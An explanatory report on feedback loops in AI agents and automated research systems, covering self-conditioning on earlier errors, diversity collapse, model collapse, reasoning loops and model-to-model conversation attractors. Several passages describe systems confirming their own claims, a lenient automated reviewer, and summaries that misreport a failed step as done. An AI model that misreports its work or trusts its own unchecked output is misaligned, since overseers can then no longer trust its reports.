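# Self-reinforcing loops in AI agents and automated research

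## How a pipeline comes to read its own output

In a self-reinforcing loop, text, code or scores that an AI system produced earlier become part of the input for what it produces next. Nearly every AI agent has such loops, as do the automated research systems that since about 2024 have begun to propose experiments, run them and write papers about the results. These loops let a system fix and extend its own work, but they can also lead it to repeat itself, narrow to a few kinds of idea, or treat its own earlier guesses as evidence.

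### What a model reads

A language model is a program that reads text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software then picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The smallest loop therefore occurs within a single answer, because every token the model produces becomes input for the next one. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers used to compute the probabilities, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context changes from one call to the next. It is the text the model reads before producing its next output, including the record of its own earlier steps. An earlier step that is missing from the context has no influence on what comes next.

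Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the model can call, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The model itself only writes text, so a program around it, called the scaffold, builds the prompt, runs any tool the model requests, adds the result to the context and determines when to call the model again. The files an agent produces make up its workspace, which can persist after the conversation ends.

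Contexts have a maximum length, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the context fills, so long jobs need a way to shorten it. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself, then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. A reset discards part of the accumulated state, usually the conversation, and keeps the rest; the agent can then reread notes it saved to a file. The summary and the notes are both the model's own writing, so each is a feedback path, a route by which a system's output becomes part of its later input.

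### One turn of the research cycle

The AI Scientist, a research pipeline from Sakana AI and several universities, for example, has many such paths. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One starts from a human-written code template, and the other writes its own starting code and searches a branching tree of experiments.

The pipeline first reads its own output when it generates ideas. In the template version, the model reads an archive of its ideas so far and proposes a batch of variations and extensions. The system adds these to the archive, and the model uses the larger archive to propose the next batch. The model also scores every idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, so the archive accumulates the system's ratings of its own ideas. As an outside check, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database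 of scientific papers, and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. The search will not catch an idea that only resembles others in the archive, because those are unpublished.

The system then plans up to five experiments, and a coding assistant edits the code for each. If a run crashes, the scaffold sends the failing code and the error message back to the assistant, which writes a patch and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment, the model writes notes in an experimental journal, which it consults when planning the next step. If it misreads the result of experiment two, the notes include that mistake as a premise for experiment three.

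The tree version has more of these paths. Each node of the tree holds a script, its plan, its results and its plots. A second model, which can read images, criticizes the plots, and its criticisms feed into later nodes. At the end of each of four stages, a model picks the most promising node as the root of the next stage, so all later nodes descend from it.

Then the system writes the paper. In the template version, it draws the results section from the journal, so errors in the journal can carry over into the manuscript. It edits the draft in several passes, each starting from the previous draft. Finally, an automated reviewer produces five reviews and merges them into one verdict. Part of the feedback to the start of the pipeline goes through people, as when Lu and colleagues used the reviewer's scores to compare configurations of the system.

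All these returning signals look alike once they are text in a context, but they have different sources. In the earlier examples, the error message came from the Python interpreter and the novelty score came from the model itself. An external check is any signal, such as a test run, a measurement or a human judgement, that determines what the system keeps and that the system did not write. An external check can still mislead if the system optimizes against it for long enough, so this report distinguishes in-loop scores from independent evaluations. An in-loop score is the measurement a system uses to decide which of its changes to keep. In autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's script for automated machine-learning experiments, an agent edits training code and keeps the edits that improve such a score. An independent evaluation uses data or criteria that the system neither sees nor optimizes.

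### What the feedback buys

The paths in that walk-through are hazardous, but the system barely works without them. A coding assistant that never sees the error message has to guess what broke, and a search that doesn't keep its best experiment has to start over each time. When Lu and colleagues let the tree search use more experimental nodes, up to 30, the resulting papers scored higher.

Those scores came from the automated reviewer, which is lenient. On 2025 conference papers its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%, the same as a human benchmark from an earlier conference. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human benchmark. A test with human reviewers provides better evidence. The team submitted three generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference,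 and one scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, and the team had hand-picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so this is a modest success with 2025 models. Still, the paper came from a chain of steps in which nearly every step read the previous step's output.

### Four failures

Repetition is the simplest kind of loop. The system produces the same or nearly the same output again and learns nothing from it, as when an agent issues the same failing command nine times. By contrast, The AI Scientist deliberately reruns experiments with different random seeds to see how much the results vary, which is good practice.

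Diversity collapse is a fall over time in the number of different kinds of output, even if their wording still varies. It is harder to detect than exact repetition because no two outputs need to match, so a check for duplicate text can miss it. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep editing different lines of code while their edits increasingly attempt the same kind of change.

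Self-confirmation means treating a claim as better supported because the system has already stated, stored or approved it. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-confirming criticism" for a version of this in systems that review their own drafts. Each round of review polishes the prose without changing whether the central claims are true. A reviewer model can flag a claim that looks unsupported, but finding out whether the experiment ran correctly requires checking the code or the data.

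Failure to stop is a fault in the loop's control and has little to do with the quality of the output. An agent may do new and useful work on every pass and still run up costs long after the job is finished. The usual guard is a bound, a fixed limit on steps, time, retries or cost that ends the loop whatever the model outputs. The AI Scientist allows four repair attempts, and it limits each experiment to two hours in the template version and each node to one hour in the tree version.

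Fixing one problem in a loop can leave others in place. A limit on run length ends a repetitive run but doesn't correct a false claim that the system stored early on. Forcing more variety can widen a search that still relies on its own bad measurements.

### An urn that remembers

The range of ideas can narrow even if no mistake occurs. A toy model from probability theory, based on drawing balls, illustrates this, though language models do not pick ideas that way.

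An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each time, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Red and black stand for two kinds of research idea, and the urn stands for the archive or context that the system reads before its next proposal. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two reds and one black, so a second red has probability 2/3, and a third has probability 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/4, as do three blacks, so the first three draws are all one colour half the time. With independent draws, such as tosses of a fair coin, this happens a quarter of the time. The first ten draws are all one colour with probability 2/11, about 18%, compared with 1 in 512 for the coin.

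Over a long run, the share of red settles at a random value. That value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a final share near 10% is as likely as one near 50% (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). One run in five ends up more lopsided than 90 to 10, even though neither colour was better and nothing went wrong in any of the runs. Economists call this lock-in.

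Conditional on the share of red a run eventually settles at, its draws behave exactly like independent tosses of a coin with that bias. So someone studying a real system who sees one run settle at 85% red cannot tell whether the cause was chance early in the run or a built-in preference for red. Distinguishing the two requires several runs from the same start.

In this urn, known as Pólya's urn, a colour with twice as many balls is twice as likely to be drawn. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) covers the general case, where a colour with n balls gets the next one with probability proportional to n raised to a power p. The shares even out if p is below 1, but if p is above 1, one colour gets every new ball from some point on. With p = 2, the first three draws match 72% of the time, and in about 54% of runs the losing colour is never drawn.

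The idea of the proof is to give each colour its own clock, with an average wait of 1/n^p for the next ball when it already has n. For p = 2, the average waits 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … have a finite sum, so a colour reaches infinitely many balls in finite time, and the first to do so leaves the other with a finite number. For p = 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so neither colour can shut the other out. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the same condition for any reinforcement rule: the reciprocals of the weights must have a finite sum.

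If each draw also adds a few balls of the colour not drawn, the share of each colour tends towards one half. Pemantle notes that this happens eventually even when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only 1 of the other. One half is then an attractor, a state towards which repeated processing moves from many starting points. But convergence can be extremely slow. With the 1,000-to-1 mix, the distance from one half shrinks in expectation like n^(−2/1001) after n draws, so halving it takes about 10^150 times as many draws. With a 4-to-1 mix, halving it takes fewer than six times as many. An outside influence therefore has to be fairly large to matter within the few hundred steps of a real run.

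### The same loop through training data

So far, the model's weights have stayed fixed and only its input has changed, but output can also return through training. Model collapse is the degradation that follows when developers train each generation of a model on text or images from the generation before. Shumailov and colleagues showed it for language models in *Nature* in 2024. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) repeats their simplest example, in which one fits a bell curve to some data, draws a sample from the curve, fits a new curve to the sample, and continues until the spread shrinks to zero. With 100 points per generation, the standard maximum-likelihood fit loses on average 1% of the variance each time, leaving less than 1% after 500 generations. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that such studies let synthetic data replace the real data. Collapse did not occur when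 the experimenters kept the real data and added the synthetic data to it. The question is not fully settled, because the share of real data still falls as synthetic data accumulate, and some later theoretical work finds collapse even in mixtures. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable with synthetic data alone and reports that a high enough ratio of real data keeps training stable.

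Self-play training deliberately does without human-written problems. In R-Zero, a 2025 method, one copy of a model writes maths questions and another learns to solve them. The solver's most common answer counts as correct, so training rewards the solver for agreeing with itself. R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording with others in the same batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty fell during training, which would suggest more variety, but the share of questions that a judge model matched to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The solver's average score on maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) sorted questions into 128 topic clusters. R-Zero's questions covered 65 clusters, compared with 89 for the untrained model.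 A single cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, nearly all asking for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

Both papers tested remedies that compare questions by more than their wording. Li and colleagues kept a memory of past questions, translated each question into a short program, and penalized new questions whose programs resembled old ones. The average maths score then rose through all five rounds, to 52.6, although the judge still matched 53% of the final questions to earlier ones. Mishra rewarded questions from rarely visited clusters, and the questions covered 107 of the 128 clusters. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 79.6% to 81.0%, a small gain from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and Mishra measured coverage with the same clusters that the reward used. Those clusters came from an existing set of competition problems, so the wider coverage depended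 on data from outside the loop.

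## Models that read their own mistakes: the running-sum experiment

Even an ordinary conversation is a feedback path, because the context holds all the model's earlier replies, some of which may be wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how such errors affect later replies by making a very easy task very long.

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a random integer from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, the user sends one word. The model has to look up the word's number, add it to a running sum that starts at zero, and reply with only the new sum. If the first word is worth 88 and the second −31, the correct replies are 88 and 57. The user's words determine each step and the dictionary supplies the numbers, so the task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Sinha and colleagues ran it 100 times on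 each of seven models: Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

The experiment measures accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is correct given the previous reply. If a model writes 58 instead of 57, then receives a word worth 10 and replies 68, the second reply counts as correct for turn accuracy, but the run counts as failed for task accuracy from the first mistake onward.

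### What a constant error rate predicts

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of H flawless steps in a row is p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For an even chance of success, s = 0.5. A model with p = 0.9 can then complete about 7 steps, one with p = 0.99 can complete 69, and one with p = 0.999 can complete 693. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is roughly −(1 − p), so the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The illusion in the paper's title is that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a benchmark of short questions.

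The real models did much worse than their accuracy on the first turn would predict. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on that turn. If a model stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would have an even chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, about what a constant 95.5% accuracy per turn would produce.

But turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, even though later steps were no harder than earlier ones. Accuracy stayed close to perfect over long runs when the model only had to look numbers up or only had to add them. It fell slowly when the model had to keep a running sum of numbers that the user supplied directly, and faster when it also had to look the numbers up.

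### Same length, more mistakes

By turn 100, the conversation is longer than at turn 1 and contains more mistakes, and either could explain the decline in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on a later turn. They kept the conversation length the same and varied only the share of past errors.

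The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier reply in the history was correct, so length causes part of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, which length can't explain. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own. They propose that it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a conversation full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

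Larger models handled long runs better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the injected errors increased. This fits the explanation, since large models are also better at picking up patterns from examples in the prompt, and here the examples are their own bad answers.

The effect disappeared when the model reasoned first. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning before they reply, were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. There are at least two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The setup also deletes the reasoning from past turns, so the model reasons from scratch on each new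 turn. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that asking a model to think step by step is not enough, because Gemma3 models given that instruction still got worse as errors accumulated. Their histories had to include their earlier reasoning, including any mistakes, so they also had more flawed text to read.

Reasoning also let models do more in one reply. Without it, even the largest models failed to add the values of more than about six words at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are from 2025, and all four companies have released much stronger models since.

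### Shorter histories, self-checks and votes

If old mistakes cause new ones, removing them from the context should help. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Accuracy held up longer with smaller windows. The running sum is ideal for this because the next answer depends only on the last sum and the new word. In a task where turn 80 depends on something from turn 3, the window would discard information the model needs. Clearing the conversation partway through a long research run is a rougher version of the same idea.

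Prompting the models to verify their previous sum, and to recalculate the whole history if necessary, before handling the new word did little to help. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the checking used so much text that they ran out of context sooner, and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely changed, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating.

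Majority voting also helped only slightly. At each turn, the experimenters sampled several direct answers from Gemma3-12B and kept the most common one, using about as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would take.

Voting can work very well under other conditions, though. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made every one correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call receives the general strategy, the current arrangement of disks and the last move, but none of the earlier history. The scaffold samples answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, and it discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer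 than 750 tokens.

If a correct answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, about one step in a billion fails. The length at which a run has a 50% chance of success rises from 693 steps to roughly 690 million.

That calculation assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one. The first assumption roughly held in the puzzle, where GPT-4.1 mini made two separate passes over 10,000 sampled steps and got no step wrong both times. In the running-sum test, all the votes on a given turn are based on the same flawed history, so they may well be wrong together. That could explain why the results differ, but it is a guess, because the tasks and models differ too. Like the sliding window, the method works only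 if a short description of the current state contains everything that matters.

### A counter that held until someone added text

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) followed up with a task that breaks errors down by type. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processes a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it must write a running count, copy a code in capitals, add two integers, and flag the code if it has appeared before. Its replies, including any mistakes, go back into the context.

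The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on one machine or in another 8,000 on a second. Adding one is much easier than a lookup followed by a two-digit addition, so this doesn't contradict the running-sum result. But the model got worse at recognizing repeated codes after step 200, and self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain all of that decline. Among steps with no earlier mistake of any type, Serval found 3 recognition errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it, though five errors is weak evidence.

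The count was less reliable than it first appeared. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the error rate for copying codes and adding integers barely changed. A list of the codes seen so far, which was meant to help, reduced recognition errors but also made the count wrong in all 20 runs.

In another test, Serval changed the count in one of the model's replies to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because each later step adds one correctly and would count as right under turn accuracy. When a line stating the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

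The reminder also prevented failures with the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block alone, in 19 with the block plus neutral filler of the same length as the reminder, and in none with the block plus the reminder. Giving the reminder only once, after the first mistake, was much less reliable. Only 8 of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 later relapsed. The correct number always came from the experimenter's program, so a real system would need its own trustworthy source for that number.

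### When the mistake is outside the text

In the running-sum task, a mistake exists only in the conversation, so replacing the wrong reply removes it. An agent's mistakes can also be in a file or a database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone removes a mistake from the history but leaves it in the file or database.

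The researchers paused 319 runs after an agent filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, had saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the runs from different versions of the history. With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. Accuracy fell to 44% when the history falsely showed the agent saving the correct value. It was 66% when the history kept the mistake and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content.

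A second test, with agents working on a database, produced the same pattern. When a change had not gone through, the completion rate was 28% with a message reporting success and 45% with one reporting failure. When the change had gone through, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%. The accurate note in the first test had an unfair advantage because it included the answer and came from the user, but the loss from the false history is still a warning for compaction, since a summary that changes "tried and failed" to "done" can be worse than the messy original.

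Mistakes left in view can even be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies tool-using agents that make several errors in one run. It reports that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix. Sinha and colleagues, however, examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 48% of failures in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general research questions) resembled self-conditioning. They based these judgments on other people's notes about why each run failed. Agents in these settings get error messages and search results as well as their own words, while the running-sum task provides neither.

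### Reasoning that goes in circles

Thinking mode protected models from the influence of their old answers, but a model also reads its own reasoning as it writes. Sometimes it gets stuck repeating the same passage until it reaches its length limit.

Older language models constantly repeated themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and tracked the probability it gave to each word. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the words had become more probable. The probabilities kept climbing with further repetitions until they levelled off. They climbed fastest for sentences that were likely to begin with. Greedy decoding, the practice of always picking the most probable next token, produces such sentences, so it is especially prone to loops. Xu and colleagues then trained the model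 on artificially repeated sentences with a penalty for continuing the repetition. The model repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text just as well.

Looping became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same long string at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while the larger model whose answers it was trained on looped in 4%. If the smaller model had learned to imitate the larger one perfectly, it would loop no more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute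 the extra looping to errors in learning.

Such errors can cause loops by making the model avoid a hard step. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate the problem 30% of the time. The student can't tell the correct step from four similar wrong ones, so it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the problem is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely action, which greedy decoding picks every time. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a path-finding puzzle with these same proportions. Under greedy decoding, it kept moving back and forth between the start and the first junction and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while guessing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

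They also found loops in which the model moves forward but keeps making the same mistake. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a contradiction, started over, and repeated the error that had caused it. In a version of the puzzle with several equally good branches, the trained model developed a slight preference for some branches and kept returning to them. Its second choice at the junction also tended to stay the same between visits, even though greedy decoding never selects a second choice. Some of the bias must therefore come from the weights, because reading its own past choices can't be the whole cause.

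Randomness helps with both problems. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, removed most loops. But the underlying errors remained, and on the harder puzzle the model still took 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would take 25. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied why a loop is hard to leave once it has begun. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the models they examined, attention concentrated on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent part. When repeated sentences fill the most recent part, they receive more and more attention, which makes another repetition more likely. The two accounts fit together fairly well, with a hard step starting the loop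 and attention keeping it going. Duan and colleagues also found that the model cycles through the same few ideas in new sentences for a while before it starts to repeat the wording.

Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models within a family loop more, while Duan and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and looping on LoopBench, their set of 700 long calculations and logic puzzles. The LoopBench figures may partly explain the difference. From the 8-billion to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of responses with repeated sentences fell from 10% to 4%, but the share with endlessly repeated digits rose from 19% to 26%. The contest problems Pipis and colleagues used seldom call for hundreds of decimal places, so they would mostly bring out repeated sentences. The strongest commercial models tested on LoopBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025,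 looped in about 5% of responses with thinking on, nearly always by repeating digits.

Because the circling starts early, Duan and colleagues could build a detector that raises an alarm when signs of a loop persist in the model's internal state over several sentences. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it caught 76% of sentence loops before the text began to repeat, on average about 49 sentences ahead. It also raised an alarm on 28% of responses that never looped. Half the responses in their test set were loops, but if only 5% were, the same rates would give about seven false alarms for every loop caught, and stopping the model at each alarm would mostly interrupt responses that were not going to loop.

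## Picture and caption loops, and models talking to themselves

In the running-sum test, the user supplied a new word on every turn. In other experiments, two models, or two copies of one model, pass pictures or text back and forth with no user, no tools, and usually no rule for keeping good outputs and discarding bad ones. Whatever such a loop settles on must come from the starting point, the instructions, the models or chance.

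### A picture, a caption, another picture

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) built a loop from two models. Stable Diffusion XL generates a picture from a text prompt, LLaVA describes the picture in at most 50 words, and the description becomes the next prompt. Neither model receives anything else from earlier rounds.

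Hintze and colleagues wanted starting prompts that differed as much as possible, so they used a language model to write one-sentence scenes. A search program then spent 2,000 rounds replacing the least unusual ones, which left 100 prompts. They ran each prompt for 100 rounds at each of seven LLaVA temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs.

One run began with a description of a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or rustic interiors. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 such motifs and called them "visual elevator music".

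The number 12 is rough because it comes from k-means, which divides any set of points into clusters, and a rule of thumb for choosing how many. The same procedure gave 14 to 20 clusters for each temperature separately, but a whole collection can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one of its parts. The same motifs turned up at every temperature, which is better evidence. LLaVA was also instructed to use "vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured dramatic skies and grand rooms.

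The team also ran 40 of the prompts through all 16 pairings of four image generators and four captioning models. They again got clusters of generic pictures, so the result doesn't depend on one pair of models. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how far the content moved per round, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%.

A few runs lasted up to 1,000 rounds. According to the press material in Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* (2025), the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds, but some runs suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze and colleagues did not analyse these long runs systematically, so nobody knows how often this happens or whether some motifs last longer than others.

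### Why common content wins

Repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a pocket calculator leads to a simple attractor. If the calculator is set to radians, the display reads 0.739 after about 20 presses, whatever the starting number, because 0.739 is its own cosine and each press brings other numbers closer to it. An attractor can also be a cycle of several states. In a process with randomness, it is usually a region that the process seldom leaves, which would explain why a run could stay with one motif for hundreds of rounds and then switch.

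The pull in the picture loop comes from lost information. Fifty words can't describe everything in a picture, so each caption leaves details out. The image generator fills the gaps with whatever usually accompanies the caption's words in its training data. The next caption describes these additions as if they had been in the original picture.

Some invented numbers show how this adds up. Suppose a picture with a prime minister loses him with probability 0.1 per round, and a picture without one gains one with probability 0.001. In general, if a is the chance of losing a detail and b the chance of gaining it, the long-run share of pictures that contain it is

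b / (a + b).

For the prime minister this is about 1%. The influence of the starting picture shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b each round, so a run that starts with him has a 13% chance of showing him after 20 rounds and almost no chance after 100. Dramatic clouds have the same chance of being lost but a 0.3 chance of being added, so they end up in 75% of pictures even if no starting prompt mentions them.

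The picture loop passes on only the latest caption, so the influence of its starting point gradually fades and it drifts towards whatever the two models tend to produce. In the urn described earlier, by contrast, early luck can permanently decide the outcome because every ball stays in the urn.

More random sampling doesn't change that tendency. If a higher temperature doubled both a and b, the prime minister's long-run share would stay at 1%, but it would reach that level sooner, with his chance of surviving to round 20 falling from 13% to 2%. Real temperature changes don't scale every probability equally, but Hintze and colleagues found a similar pattern. They measured changes in meaning on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means roughly unrelated. Each round changed the description by about 0.22 at high temperatures, compared with 0.13 at low ones, but the runs ended only slightly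 further from their starting prompts, at 0.87 compared with 0.85. The extra randomness made the runs move around more, mostly among the same motifs.

Hintze and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people pass a story or drawing along a chain from memory, and it drifts towards what the participants already expect. They suspect that the lighthouses reflect the stock and tourist photographs common in training data, though they did not retrain a model on different pictures to check. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop from prompts such as "a person feeling happy", which don't specify age or gender. The pictures drifted towards younger and, mainly for prompts about emotions, more female-presenting people, so the loop filled gaps with a social stereotype as well as scenery.

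Longer captions should slow the drift because they lose less information each round. Hintze and colleagues tried to test this but found that their measure of meaning wasn't comparable between short and long texts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from chains of machine translation. It found that distortion accumulates along the chain, and that careful prompting can reduce it but not prevent it.

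### Paraphrases that take turns

Text loops can settle into a much narrower pattern than a motif. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a passage, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two phrasings rather than keep finding new ones. In one example, the US Senate filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

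Wang and colleagues scored how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier, where 1 is an exact match. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60, while a direct paraphrase scores only about 0.32 against its source.

The instruction to paraphrase helps explain why the model alternates between two versions. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the model can't repeat version B when given B. But if B is a natural rewording of A, A is usually a natural rewording of B, and A already has the kind of phrasing the model tends to produce. When the experimenters also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both, it settled into a cycle of three.

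Choosing randomly among four prompts each round did not break the cycle, nor did rotating through four different models. Raising the temperature did not break it before the text became nonsense. A prompt asking for more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after each round helped if the edits disrupted sentence structure. Swapping words lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 0.73.

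But this loop did select among its outputs. By default, the program generated ten candidates each round and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, which favours familiar phrasing. Picking a candidate at random reduced the cycling with little loss of meaning, so the default setting probably made the cycling stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from similar chains of rephrasing and of translation into another language and back. Some chains settled on a few recurring sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment ended. Repeated processing could raise or lower diversity, depending on factors such as the temperature and the starting sentence. Randomness can therefore keep the wording varied, which is compatible with the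 picture results because new sentences can keep describing the same subject, such as a lighthouse.

### Two copies of Claude

Unlike these chains, a conversation between two models lets both read everything said so far. In 2025, Anthropic reported connecting two copies of Claude Opus 4 with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per transcript on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

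Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained for this behavior. One suggested explanation is that each copy answers the other's warmth with slightly more warmth, so a small bias grows over many turns. That fits the transcripts, but it doesn't explain why the theme is spiritual.

When either copy could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed some philosophy and exchanged thanks but had not reached the spiritual phase. The later messages may therefore come partly from a setup that required another reply when neither copy had anything left to say. Deployed agents that answer each other with no way to end the conversation have the same problem.

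Later Claude models ended their conversations differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of a similar test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for seven models. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1 conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. About 57% of Opus 4.6 conversations and 66% of Sonnet 4.6 conversations dwindled to single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview conversations, the two copies talked coherently but in circles about why they couldn't finish. The procedure was the same for all seven models, so the endings must depend heavily on how Anthropic trained each one.

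### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, compared models from several companies, with seven models in the main comparison. They had pairs of models debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one arguing for a position and the other against it. Some pairs were copies of the same model and others were two different models. To compare how the debates ended, they converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic.

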